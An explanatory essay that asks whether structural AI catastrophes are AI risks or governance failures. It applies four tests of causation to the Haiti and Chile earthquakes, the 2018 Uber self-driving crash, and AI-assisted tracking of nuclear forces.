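# Whether structural AI catastrophes count as AI risk or as governance failure

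## What the question is, and four ways to name the cause of a disaster

A structural AI catastrophe is a disaster caused mainly by incentives and the interaction of many actors. It requires neither a malicious user nor a malfunctioning machine. For example, companies, armies and governments might hand more and more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) because their rivals are doing so. With no rule to stop them, they might make choices that each seem sensible at the time but together lead to an outcome nobody wanted. The best-known pictures of AI disaster instead have a culprit, either a person who uses an AI system to do harm or a system that does something its makers never intended.

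Writers on AI safety and AI policy disagree about how to classify disasters that have no culprit. Some count them as AI risks like any other, because they would not happen without AI. Others count them as governance failures, because the machines worked but the institutions that should have set the terms of their use failed. People who treat a disaster as an AI risk tend to blame developers and look to laboratories for a remedy, while people who treat it as a governance failure look to legislatures, regulators and treaties. Funders who set money aside for AI risk also have to decide whether a problem of markets or diplomacy qualifies.

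### Accident, misuse and structure

For some years researchers divided the risks of AI into two kinds. *Accident risk* is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, and *misuse risk* is the risk that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning, gave an early technical definition of accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a learning system, for example when its designers specify the wrong objective. The standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone, and a standard example of misuse is a forger releasing a fake video to disrupt an election.

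Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both headings draw attention to the last step in a causal chain: the person who misused the technology, or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for offenders. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railway schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive fears into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a mechanism but not its strength.

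They called the missing view "structural", after the social scientist's contrast between structure and agency. Someone who thinks about misuse wants to change a malicious individual's motives or access, while someone who thinks about accidents wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, one agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. The structural view starts from the suspicion that many situations have no such agent, and that the danger would stay about the same whichever individual one reformed. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set the snow moving.

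Two questions follow from the image. The first is how AI changes people's incentives, including those of well-intentioned and competent people. If AI strengthens attack more than defence in computer networks, states have more reason to break into each other's systems early and to escalate fast in a crisis. If AI favours large firms over small ones, markets move toward monopoly. The example that analysts had worked out in most detail by 2019 is nuclear deterrence, where AI can change incentives without taking part in any fighting. The second question is how existing incentives change what people do with AI. A standard case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, because commercial pressure had shaped the engineers' safety decisions long before the crash. Another is the position of Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that the United States would adopt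 autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an edge from fighting at machine speed.

The two directions can also reinforce each other. For example, a firm cuts testing to keep up with its rivals, its faster release puts more pressure on them, and they cut testing too. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) puts such feedback loops in a separate category, alongside causes in the structure and causes in the system. It treats accidents and misuse as more proximate risks, influenced by larger social and technical forces.

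### A way of looking, or a kind of risk

If structural risk is a third category alongside accidents and misuse, people can ask how much AI risk belongs in it. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, placed the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or equally permanent ruin) in this category and compared it to climate change. Clarke and Whittlestone objected to this kind of question in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Drawing on a talk by Zwetsloot, they argued that "structural" primarily names a perspective on risk, which involves asking how incentives make harmful actions more likely. Since anyone can take this perspective on any accident or misuse, it may make no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" deserves as a whole.

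A simple example supports them. Suppose a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and requires both a hidden flaw in a system and commercial pressure to release the system before anyone has tested it properly. Repairing the flaw would cut the risk to zero. So would removing the pressure, because the tests would then go ahead and catch the flaw. Each factor therefore accounts for all of the risk, so the risk can't be divided into shares, which would add up to 200 per cent. Clarke and Whittlestone recommend a more modest comparison that still works. They compare how far a given risk would fall if somebody changed the incentives with how far it would fall if somebody did something else. The example is also consistent with a looser version of Krueger's claim, that incentives may well matter in most of the scenarios that worry people, even if no percentage of the danger belongs to them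 alone.

The ambiguity also affects empirical claims. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI systems can use to act for their users, lists four areas of risk from AI agents: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It describes the structural risks as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. If "structural" names a category of harm (society-wide harm from large numbers of agents standing in imperfectly for human workers), that claim can be checked, and it may have been fair in March 2026. The claim cannot mean that incentives had played no part in any harm involving an agent, because if "structural" names a perspective on harm, establishing that would require examining each mistake and each misuse separately.

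The most careful definition of the category comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe (2025). They define structural risks as harms from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. (Alignment means, roughly, that a system pursues what the people it serves want.) They say their four areas of risk overlap, do not cover everything and are not a categorisation. They separated the areas by the kind of countermeasure each needs.

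Clarke and Whittlestone still found it helpful at times to speak of risks that arise mostly from structural factors, provided that one accepts the category's vague edges. Clarke was more critical of the vocabulary in a later comment under the essay, arguing that things can go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. One could name each case after the cause that it mostly involves, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

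That complaint also applies to the definition of a structural catastrophe, which depends on the word "mainly". A thought experiment makes the definition firmer. A disaster was structural if it would have happened even if every user had meant well and every system had worked as its makers intended. Otherwise the case is mixed, though incentives may still have contributed a great deal and a structural perspective may still be the most useful one. Most real cases are probably mixed.

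### Governance failure, and whether it needs a governor

A *governance failure* is a failure by institutions to make, enforce or agree on rules that could feasibly have prevented a harm. For example, a legislature may never pass a law on testing, an inspectorate may have the law but never inspect, or governments may open talks on a treaty and then abandon them. The definition includes "feasibly" because one can imagine a rule that would have prevented almost any harm. Without that limit, every road death would count as a governance failure because no government has banned cars.

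Within a country, the idea of governance failure is fairly clear. Legislatures, agencies and courts are responsible for setting rules and assigning liability, and the main obstacle in practice, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is that regulators lack resources and competence. Between countries, there is no overarching legitimate authority that could impose even a perfect scheme on everyone. If two states automate their weapons out of fear of each other and stumble into a war, it is unclear which institution failed.

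The philosopher Sarah McGrath (2005) gives the example of a plant that dies because nobody waters it. Barry did not water it, but neither did Carlos, who lives in Australia, nor did many other people. Yet only Barry's omission seems to have killed the plant, because only Barry was supposed to water it. An absent regulator resembles Barry when a country has made it responsible for preventing a disaster, but in relations between states, nobody may have that responsibility.

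The word "agree" in the definition answers part of this. States can supply a missing authority by treaty, and they have done so under strain. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If governments could have reached such an agreement and didn't, they failed jointly, though each can blame the others. It is harder to tell whether an agreement was achievable. According to the same essay, international rules require a sufficiently common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish those who cross them, and even these do not guarantee success.

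That list can serve as a rough check on feasibility. If inspectors could have monitored a limit and enough governments accepted that there was a problem, calling the disaster a "governance failure" assigns real blame. If nobody had any way to detect cheating, the term expresses more regret than blame. It may then be better to say that the technology created a danger which no available institution could manage, and natural to call that danger an AI risk. The two labels therefore compete less than they appear to, since "AI risk" refers to the source of a danger and "governance failure" means that somebody could have contained it and did not.

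### Four tests for "the cause"

Disputes over the label are usually disputes over what caused the disaster, and any disaster has a great many causes. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and that philosophers had no right to call only one of them the cause. People still single out one cause in ordinary life, in court and in politics, and four ways of doing so matter here.

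The simplest way is to name the *proximate cause*, the last significant link in the chain before the harm. (Lawyers use the phrase more loosely, for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability.) Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised this habit. It also explains why Clarke and Whittlestone speak of "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI. In these cases the last link need not have anything to do with AI, as when AI speeds up research in biotechnology and somebody later uses the results to do damage. Experiments have found a similar habit. When two people perform the same action one after the other, subjects tend to name the second person as the cause, although the preference almost disappears if only the first broke a norm. The test also depends on a judgement about which links are significant, because the last link before most deaths is a physical event in the body, and nobody ends the explanation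 there.

A *but-for cause* is a condition without which the harm would not have happened. In *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*, the philosopher of history William Dray describes how historians apply the test. They "think away" the suggested cause and judge, from everything else they know about the particular situation, what difference its absence would have made. This judgement doesn't require a general law. For example, Louis XIV's wars can be the cause of his unpopularity even though kings can become unpopular for many other reasons.

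The but-for test counts too many things as causes. Oxygen, for example, is a but-for cause of every house fire. The test also misses some real causes, as *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) shows with a short story. Assassin poisons a victim's drink while Backup stands ready to poison it if Assassin does not. The victim would have died whatever Assassin did, so by the but-for test Assassin's poison did not cause the death, which is absurd.

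The story applies to structural catastrophes because competitors act as backups for one another. If a rival would have released a dangerous product a month later, the company that released it first can truthfully say that holding back would have changed nothing. The definition in Shah and colleagues comes close to describing this situation, since it covers harms that no change in a single person or system would have prevented. The but-for test can therefore clear every participant when it is applied to them one at a time. It identifies a cause again if it is applied to all of them together, or to the absence of a rule that would have bound them all. In the cases that follow, the answer depends largely on which of these the test is applied to.

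A *norm violation* is a departure from what was expected or required, and people tend to single out such departures as "the" cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed this idea in *Causation in the Law*. People say that a spark caused a fire and treat the oxygen as a mere condition, because oxygen is normally present and sparks are not. But if a factory process required keeping oxygen out and some leaked in, they would call the leak the cause.

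Hitchcock and Knobe report an experiment on the same habit. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both acts were equally necessary to the shortage, but subjects on average agreed that Professor Smith caused the problem (5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and disagreed that the assistant did.

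A norm in this theory has a statistical side, what usually happens, and an evaluative side, what ought to happen. The professors in the story took pens all the time, so the verdict in that case rested on the evaluative side. The two sides can separate in a more troubling way when risky conduct gradually becomes usual. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind three technological disasters, and argues that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift toward failure, without negligence or malice. If that is right, no single step stands out, and an investigator who looks for a departure from the norm finds none. The test is hardest to apply to a structural catastrophe in which all the participants did what everyone expected of them.

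Philosophers also disagree about what the experiments show. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that norms influence which causes people name, but argues that the evidence better supports a theory of causation itself that leaves norms out. For a dispute about labels, it is enough that norms influence which causes people name. If people name whatever broke a norm as the cause, two people with different ideas of what companies and governments owe the public will name different causes, and more facts about the disaster may not resolve their disagreement.

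Under the *remedy test*, the cause of a disaster is the condition that someone could best have changed. The test comes from the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood, who wrote in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that a cause, in one sense of the word, is a handle, something people can produce or prevent in order to control something else. According to Dray, Collingwood concluded that what counts as the cause depends on who is asking. A chemist, a night-watchman and an investigator from City Hall will each name a different cause for the same explosion, because each would take different steps to prevent the next one. By this test, a machine-learning researcher can call a disaster an AI problem and an official can call it a governance problem without either being mistaken.

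Collingwood himself distrusted this use of "cause". *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* advises dropping the word in such cases and speaking of means and ends. "Weak regulation caused the disaster" then becomes "better regulation would have been a good means of preventing it", a practical claim for which one can ask for evidence. Dray also removed the most paradoxical part of the doctrine by requiring only that the condition be under some human being's control, not necessarily the speaker's. The remaining difficulty is how to define "best". In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed a legal standard under which the party that caused an accident is the one that could have avoided it at the least cost. That cost can be calculated, at least in principle, for a company that could have waited six months or a parliament that could have passed a two-page law, but it is much harder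 to calculate for a treaty that nobody negotiated.

The remedy test and the norm test often agree. Hitchcock and Knobe think this is because paying attention to norms steers people toward suitable targets for intervention. A student who fails an exam could reflect that they would have avoided failing if a lion had eaten the teacher beforehand, or if they had drunk less the night before, but only the drinking is worth thinking about. In a structural catastrophe, the two tests may disagree, because there may be no broken norm even though an institution that nobody had thought to blame could provide a good remedy.

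The cases below go through all four tests, starting with two earthquakes in which no one disputes what the technology did.

### Haiti and Chile, 2010

On 12 January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti near Port-au-Prince. The Haitian government put the death toll at 316,000. Independent estimates are much lower, some below 100,000. On 27 February, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of central Chile and killed about 525 people. Each whole step in magnitude means roughly 32 times as much energy, so the Chilean earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as the Haitian one. Even at 100,000 deaths, Haiti lost around 190 times as many people as Chile.

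Disaster researchers describe such differences with three terms. The *hazard* is the damaging event, here the shaking of the ground. *Exposure* is the number of people and the amount of property in its way. *Vulnerability* is how easily those people and that property come to harm. A common shorthand multiplies them:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The formula is only schematic, but because it multiplies its factors, there is no disaster if any of them is zero. A huge earthquake kills nobody if it strikes under an empty desert or under a city whose buildings all stay standing. Chile had a long record of great earthquakes, strict building rules and a law that made a building's first owner liable for structural faults for years. Haiti had no enforced national building code, and heavy, poorly reinforced concrete collapsed on the people inside.

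This popular comparison is imperfect because the two countries differed in exposure as well as vulnerability. Haiti's earthquake was shallow, and its epicentre was about 25 kilometres from a crowded capital, whereas Chile's began deeper and under the sea. Building rules therefore can't explain the whole gap, but they explain some of it, since strong shaking reached several Chilean cities and most of their modern buildings stayed up.

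Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner had made the general argument in a 1976 *Nature* article, "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters". The number of large disasters had risen over the preceding decades, with no sign that the earth or the climate had become correspondingly more violent. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, for social and economic reasons. That conclusion survives today as the slogan that no disaster is natural. Better record-keeping may account for part of the rise, but their conclusion does not rest on the trend alone.

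Haiti's disaster has several causes under the four tests. The proximate cause of most of the deaths was falling concrete. The earthquake and the weak buildings were both but-for causes, since most of the victims would have lived if either had been absent. The result of the norm test depends on which norm is used. The earthquake was the statistical anomaly, because Port-au-Prince had suffered nothing like it since the eighteenth century, while weak concrete was ordinary. But the buildings were the violation by engineers' standards. Under the remedy test, the cause was the way people built, because nobody could have stopped the earthquake.

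Whether the deaths in Haiti count as a governance failure depends on whether Haiti, one of the poorest states in the Americas, could feasibly have enforced rules like Chile's, which would have saved many lives. That is uncertain, and anyone who thinks it could not must attribute the deaths to poverty or to the history behind it. The clearest governance failure of the two disasters happened in Chile, where a tsunami killed more than a hundred people. The navy's hydrographic service was responsible for warning the coast, but it withdrew its tsunami alert while waves were still arriving, and so failed some of the coastal towns.

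"Governing Boring Apocalypses" (2018), by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, applies this way of thinking to existential risk. It argues that research in the field had concentrated on hazards, meaning discrete and dramatic causes such as a supervolcano, a nuclear war or a misaligned AI system. Ordinary processes might instead weaken humanity's own arrangements until a modest shock was enough to ruin it. In the paper's view, attention to vulnerability and exposure would widen the range of policies on offer. This approach is attractive for structural catastrophes because one can grant that an AI system is part of the cause, as the earthquake was in Haiti, and still hold that society's weaknesses, like Haiti's weak buildings, are the main cause.

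The analogy fails in an important way because people make AI but do not make earthquakes, apart from the tremors set off by mining and wastewater injection. In Haiti, the remedy test pointed to vulnerability partly because no one could prevent the earthquake. With AI, the hazard is a product, and its makers can design it differently, test it for longer, sell it to fewer customers or decline to build it. Each of those choices is as good a candidate for the handle as any institutional reform. Saying "no disaster is natural" about an earthquake moves responsibility from nature to people, but making the same argument about AI moves it from developers to other people.

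With AI, unlike with earthquakes, the terms of the formula are also not independent of each other. A fault line does not affect the building code before it slips, but AI can change the incentives of the firms and governments whose caution everyone else depends on. The hazard can therefore increase the vulnerability before any harm occurs, a possibility that underlies the first of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions. Anyone who wants to count weak institutions as a separate cause, and attribute that weakness wholly to governance, has to show that AI did not contribute to it.

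## The 2018 Uber crash: a machine's error, a company's decision or a regulator's absence

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as an example of an accident that seemed technical but had commercial pressure behind it. Nine months after their essay, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its findings support their general point but contradict some details of their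 account.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. According to the NTSB, the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds it switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", the label for an unknown object, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

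These changes mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and an assumed goal, such as following a lane in the direction of traffic. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. Its designers had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, although Uber's operators routinely met people doing this and trained for it.

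The software did not place the pedestrian fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around her. The car's response then depended on two braking systems.

Uber's own system could brake, but its engineers had restricted it. In an emergency it delayed braking for one second so that the software could verify the hazard and the operator could take over. No alert sounded when that second began. Afterwards the system braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision, and it capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g. If the collision was unavoidable within those limits, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

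Volvo's factory-fitted system could also brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Her phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where investigators concluded she had put it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

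### Correcting the 2019 account

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. In their account, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

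Only Volvo's emergency braking system was turned off. The reasons the NTSB recorded were technical. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Uber's emergency braking was on, but the company had restricted it because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Early detection would not have been enough for Uber's system, because it did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had started braking then, a rough calculation suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. The one-second delay therefore mattered less than the earlier failure to predict her path.

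The 2019 account also omits Vasquez, whose inattention the NTSB put first among the causes. The NTSB's report mentions neither competitors nor the chief executive. The claim about commercial pressure could still be true, because Uber could have wanted both to avoid false alarms and to look good, but the claim needs other evidence.

Some of that evidence is in the NTSB's findings on staffing. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, and told investigators that this allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. The technical reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking also look weaker in hindsight, because engineers resolved the conflict between the two companies'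 systems after the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

### The official causes under the four tests

The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention. The NTSB attributed all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture, meaning its shared values and habits for managing danger. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight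 of testing.

| Factor | Proximate cause | But-for cause | Norm violation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez's distraction | Yes, together with the software's failure to brake | Very likely | Yes: she broke a company rule, and state law bars drivers from watching video | Weak on its own, because people monitor reliable machines badly |
| Uber's risk assessment | No | Likely, judging by Volvo's simulation | Yes, by the standards of safety management | Strong: Uber could redesign the braking |
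| Uber's oversight of operators | No | Plausible | Yes: Uber had a phone ban but rarely checked | Strong: the cars already had inward-facing cameras |
| Uber's neglect of complacency | No | Plausible: a second person might have seen Herzberg | Yes, compared with companies that used two people | Strong: Uber could restore the second person |
| Herzberg's crossing | Partly | Yes | Yes in law, though such crossings were common | Limited: better signs and road design |
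| Arizona's oversight | No | Uncertain | Only if a state ought to review tests in advance | Strong in principle |

The but-for test counts almost everyone as a cause. The norm test is clearest for the two individuals, because both broke written laws, and least clear for Arizona, which had not required itself or anyone else to review a test with an operator on board. Arizona had the authority to require a review, because American states regulate how people operate vehicles on public roads. In that respect it is more like Barry, who was supposed to water the plant, than Carlos in Australia.

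The remedy test produces the sharpest contrast, because the NTSB named a distracted employee as the probable cause but addressed all six of its recommendations to institutions. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials, and one to Uber. This is consistent if "probable cause" means the most obvious failure just before the harm and the recommendations address what somebody could best change.

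It is harder to establish whether better state oversight would have saved Herzberg. California required a permit for testing, and Uber had presumably satisfied the state's reviewers, since it also tested in San Francisco. A permit requirement alone might therefore have changed nothing. The NTSB asked Arizona for a more specific rule, under which developers would explain in an application how they would manage inattentive operators, and experts would evaluate the application before testing began. Such a rule would have addressed the weakness that mattered in Tempe. It was also feasible, since Pennsylvania issued similar guidance within four months of the crash. The crash was therefore plausibly a governance failure as well as an accident involving AI.

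### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, without explaining why, and returned the case (Polk, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

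Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. He also disputed that she was watching the show, claiming that it was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. Vasquez had instead told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

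*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named the pattern that many people see in this outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish had posted a draft in 2016, before the crash, so she did not base the concept on Vasquez.

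The concept fits how punishment was distributed in Tempe, where the only criminal conviction went to the person in the driver's seat, but it fits her control over the car less well. Vasquez could have braked or steered at any moment, and she knowingly broke a rule by watching television, so the blame was not simply misplaced. The better argument in her defence is that Uber could have predicted what she did. Research consistently finds that people supervise automation badly, and that they do worse when the machine rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode. In the eleven months up to February 2018, Uber's occasional video checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and the company had retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that operators used their phones, but it treated this as a problem of individual discipline and meanwhile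 removed the colleague who might have noticed.

### Which remedies followed

If the software was at fault, the natural remedy is better perception. Uber changed its software to keep an object's path history even when the classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even if that can only reduce the impact. In the company's own simulation, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. If Vasquez was at fault, the remedy is closer monitoring of operators, and Uber restored the second person and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. For its management failures, the company created a separate safety department and began a formal safety management system that it expected to complete by 2024. Uber sold the self-driving business before then, to a start-up called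 Aurora, in a deal announced in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

Uber had made most of these changes by December 2018, when it resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Public authorities moved more slowly. Pennsylvania's new permit process was voluntary, although every company testing there went through it. Arizona suspended Uber's tests but had not changed its general rules when the NTSB reported in November 2019, so other developers could still test there as Uber had. NHTSA invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order helps regulators learn from crashes but doesn't require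 a safety plan beforehand.

### Responsibility for automated vehicles in 2026

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance who is responsible for a car that drives itself. Before such a car can go into ordinary use, the government must authorise it, and a company known as the "authorised self-driving entity" must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the car's own driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and for driving properly after the car has signalled, with enough notice, that they must take over. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators. These companies commit a crime if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone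 dies as a result. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

This arrangement would leave much less room for a moral crumple zone, but it would probably not have protected Vasquez. The immunity covers authorised vehicles, and hers was a prototype. In British trials, the ordinary law still treats a safety driver as the driver. The Act is also not yet fully in force. Under the plan the government announced in June 2025, small commercial pilots would start in spring 2026, but the main rules on responsibility would not apply until the second half of 2027.

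In the United States, responsibility still depends largely on state law. For example, a California law passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### How far the case extends

Incentives contributed to Uber's crash, but it was not a structural harm as Shah and colleagues define the term, because their definition excludes harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system would have prevented. Vasquez could have watched the road, and Uber could have left Volvo's automatic braking on or kept a second person in the car. Any of these changes would probably have saved Herzberg, since nobody was waiting to cause the same death, as Backup was in the poisoning story.

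An AI system was also directly involved in the crash. It recorded its classifications to a tenth of a second, a camera recorded the operator's eyes, and investigators could trace each design decision to one company. Prosecutors and regulators could therefore identify the people and organisations involved, even if they disagreed about which to hold responsible. A structural catastrophe may not leave such a record, because the decisions behind it may be spread over many organisations and years, and the event that directly causes the harm may not involve AI.

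Competition between the states may have been the most structural part of the case. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had not applied for permits, and Arizona's governor publicly welcomed the cars to his state. A state that demands a safety plan risks losing the company, the jobs and the publicity to a neighbour that doesn't. Arizona could still have acted alone, as Pennsylvania later did, but a federal requirement would have removed every state's incentive to go without a plan.

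## A nuclear war made likelier by AI, in which no AI system takes part

In Tempe, the software was driving the car that killed Elaine Herzberg. AI could also raise the risk of a disaster much less directly. Suppose one state uses AI to find another state's hidden nuclear weapons. The second state is no longer confident that those weapons would survive an attack, and in the next crisis its leaders fire early for fear of losing them. People give every order, and the missiles are of a type that long predates modern AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought it would still be correct to say that AI had raised the risk of the war.

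### How better tracking could lead to war

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with a devastating one. While both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal. The number of weapons that would survive matters more than the number a state owns, so states hide or protect their weapons. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described these methods in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places.

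An attacker could defeat these precautions by destroying every weapon at once, by cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or by shooting down whatever the victim managed to launch. AI might help with all of these, but the scenario here depends on finding the weapons. Software could search for submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which might pick up a wake on the surface. Engineers could also train image-recognition software on photographs of the trucks, some from parades in Beijing, and run it on satellite images that analysts have no time to examine. Even rough locations would help, because in most of the published modelling the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

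The threatened state may also have a reason to attack, even though its enemy is stronger. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains this as a reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government that wants only to be left alone counts peace as a loss of 0 and being hit first as a loss of 100. If both sides have secure forces, hitting first also brings a loss of 100, because the enemy retaliates in full, so the government never gains by attacking first. If the forces are vulnerable, hitting first might bring a loss of only 80, because the government uses its missiles before it loses them and destroys some of the enemy's. It then does better by attacking whenever it thinks the enemy is more than 80 per cent likely to attack. That threshold is high, but each side knows that the other can make the same calculation, so each side's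 estimate of the danger rises.

Fear can also be dangerous before anyone decides to strike. A government may adopt *launch on warning*, a policy of firing as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. A false alarm could then start a war. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). A government might also drive its missile trucks faster, or authorize lower-ranking officers to launch in case an enemy cuts off the leadership. Winter-Levy pointed out that both measures protect the weapons but make accidents likelier.

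### How plausible the path is

The sceptics' case is strongest for submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improves detection, and only gradually. He considers it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reaches a similar conclusion for two reasons. Background noise, jamming and decoys limit what any algorithm can extract from the data. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home, where Russia and China keep their submarines, so the sensors are likely to protect those submarines before they threaten them.

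Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines, but they are still easy to hide. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how states operate mobile missiles can keep them survivable today. Lalwani mentioned dummy vehicles and netting over roads. An attacker would also have to find everything at once, without ever having rehearsed the attack. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

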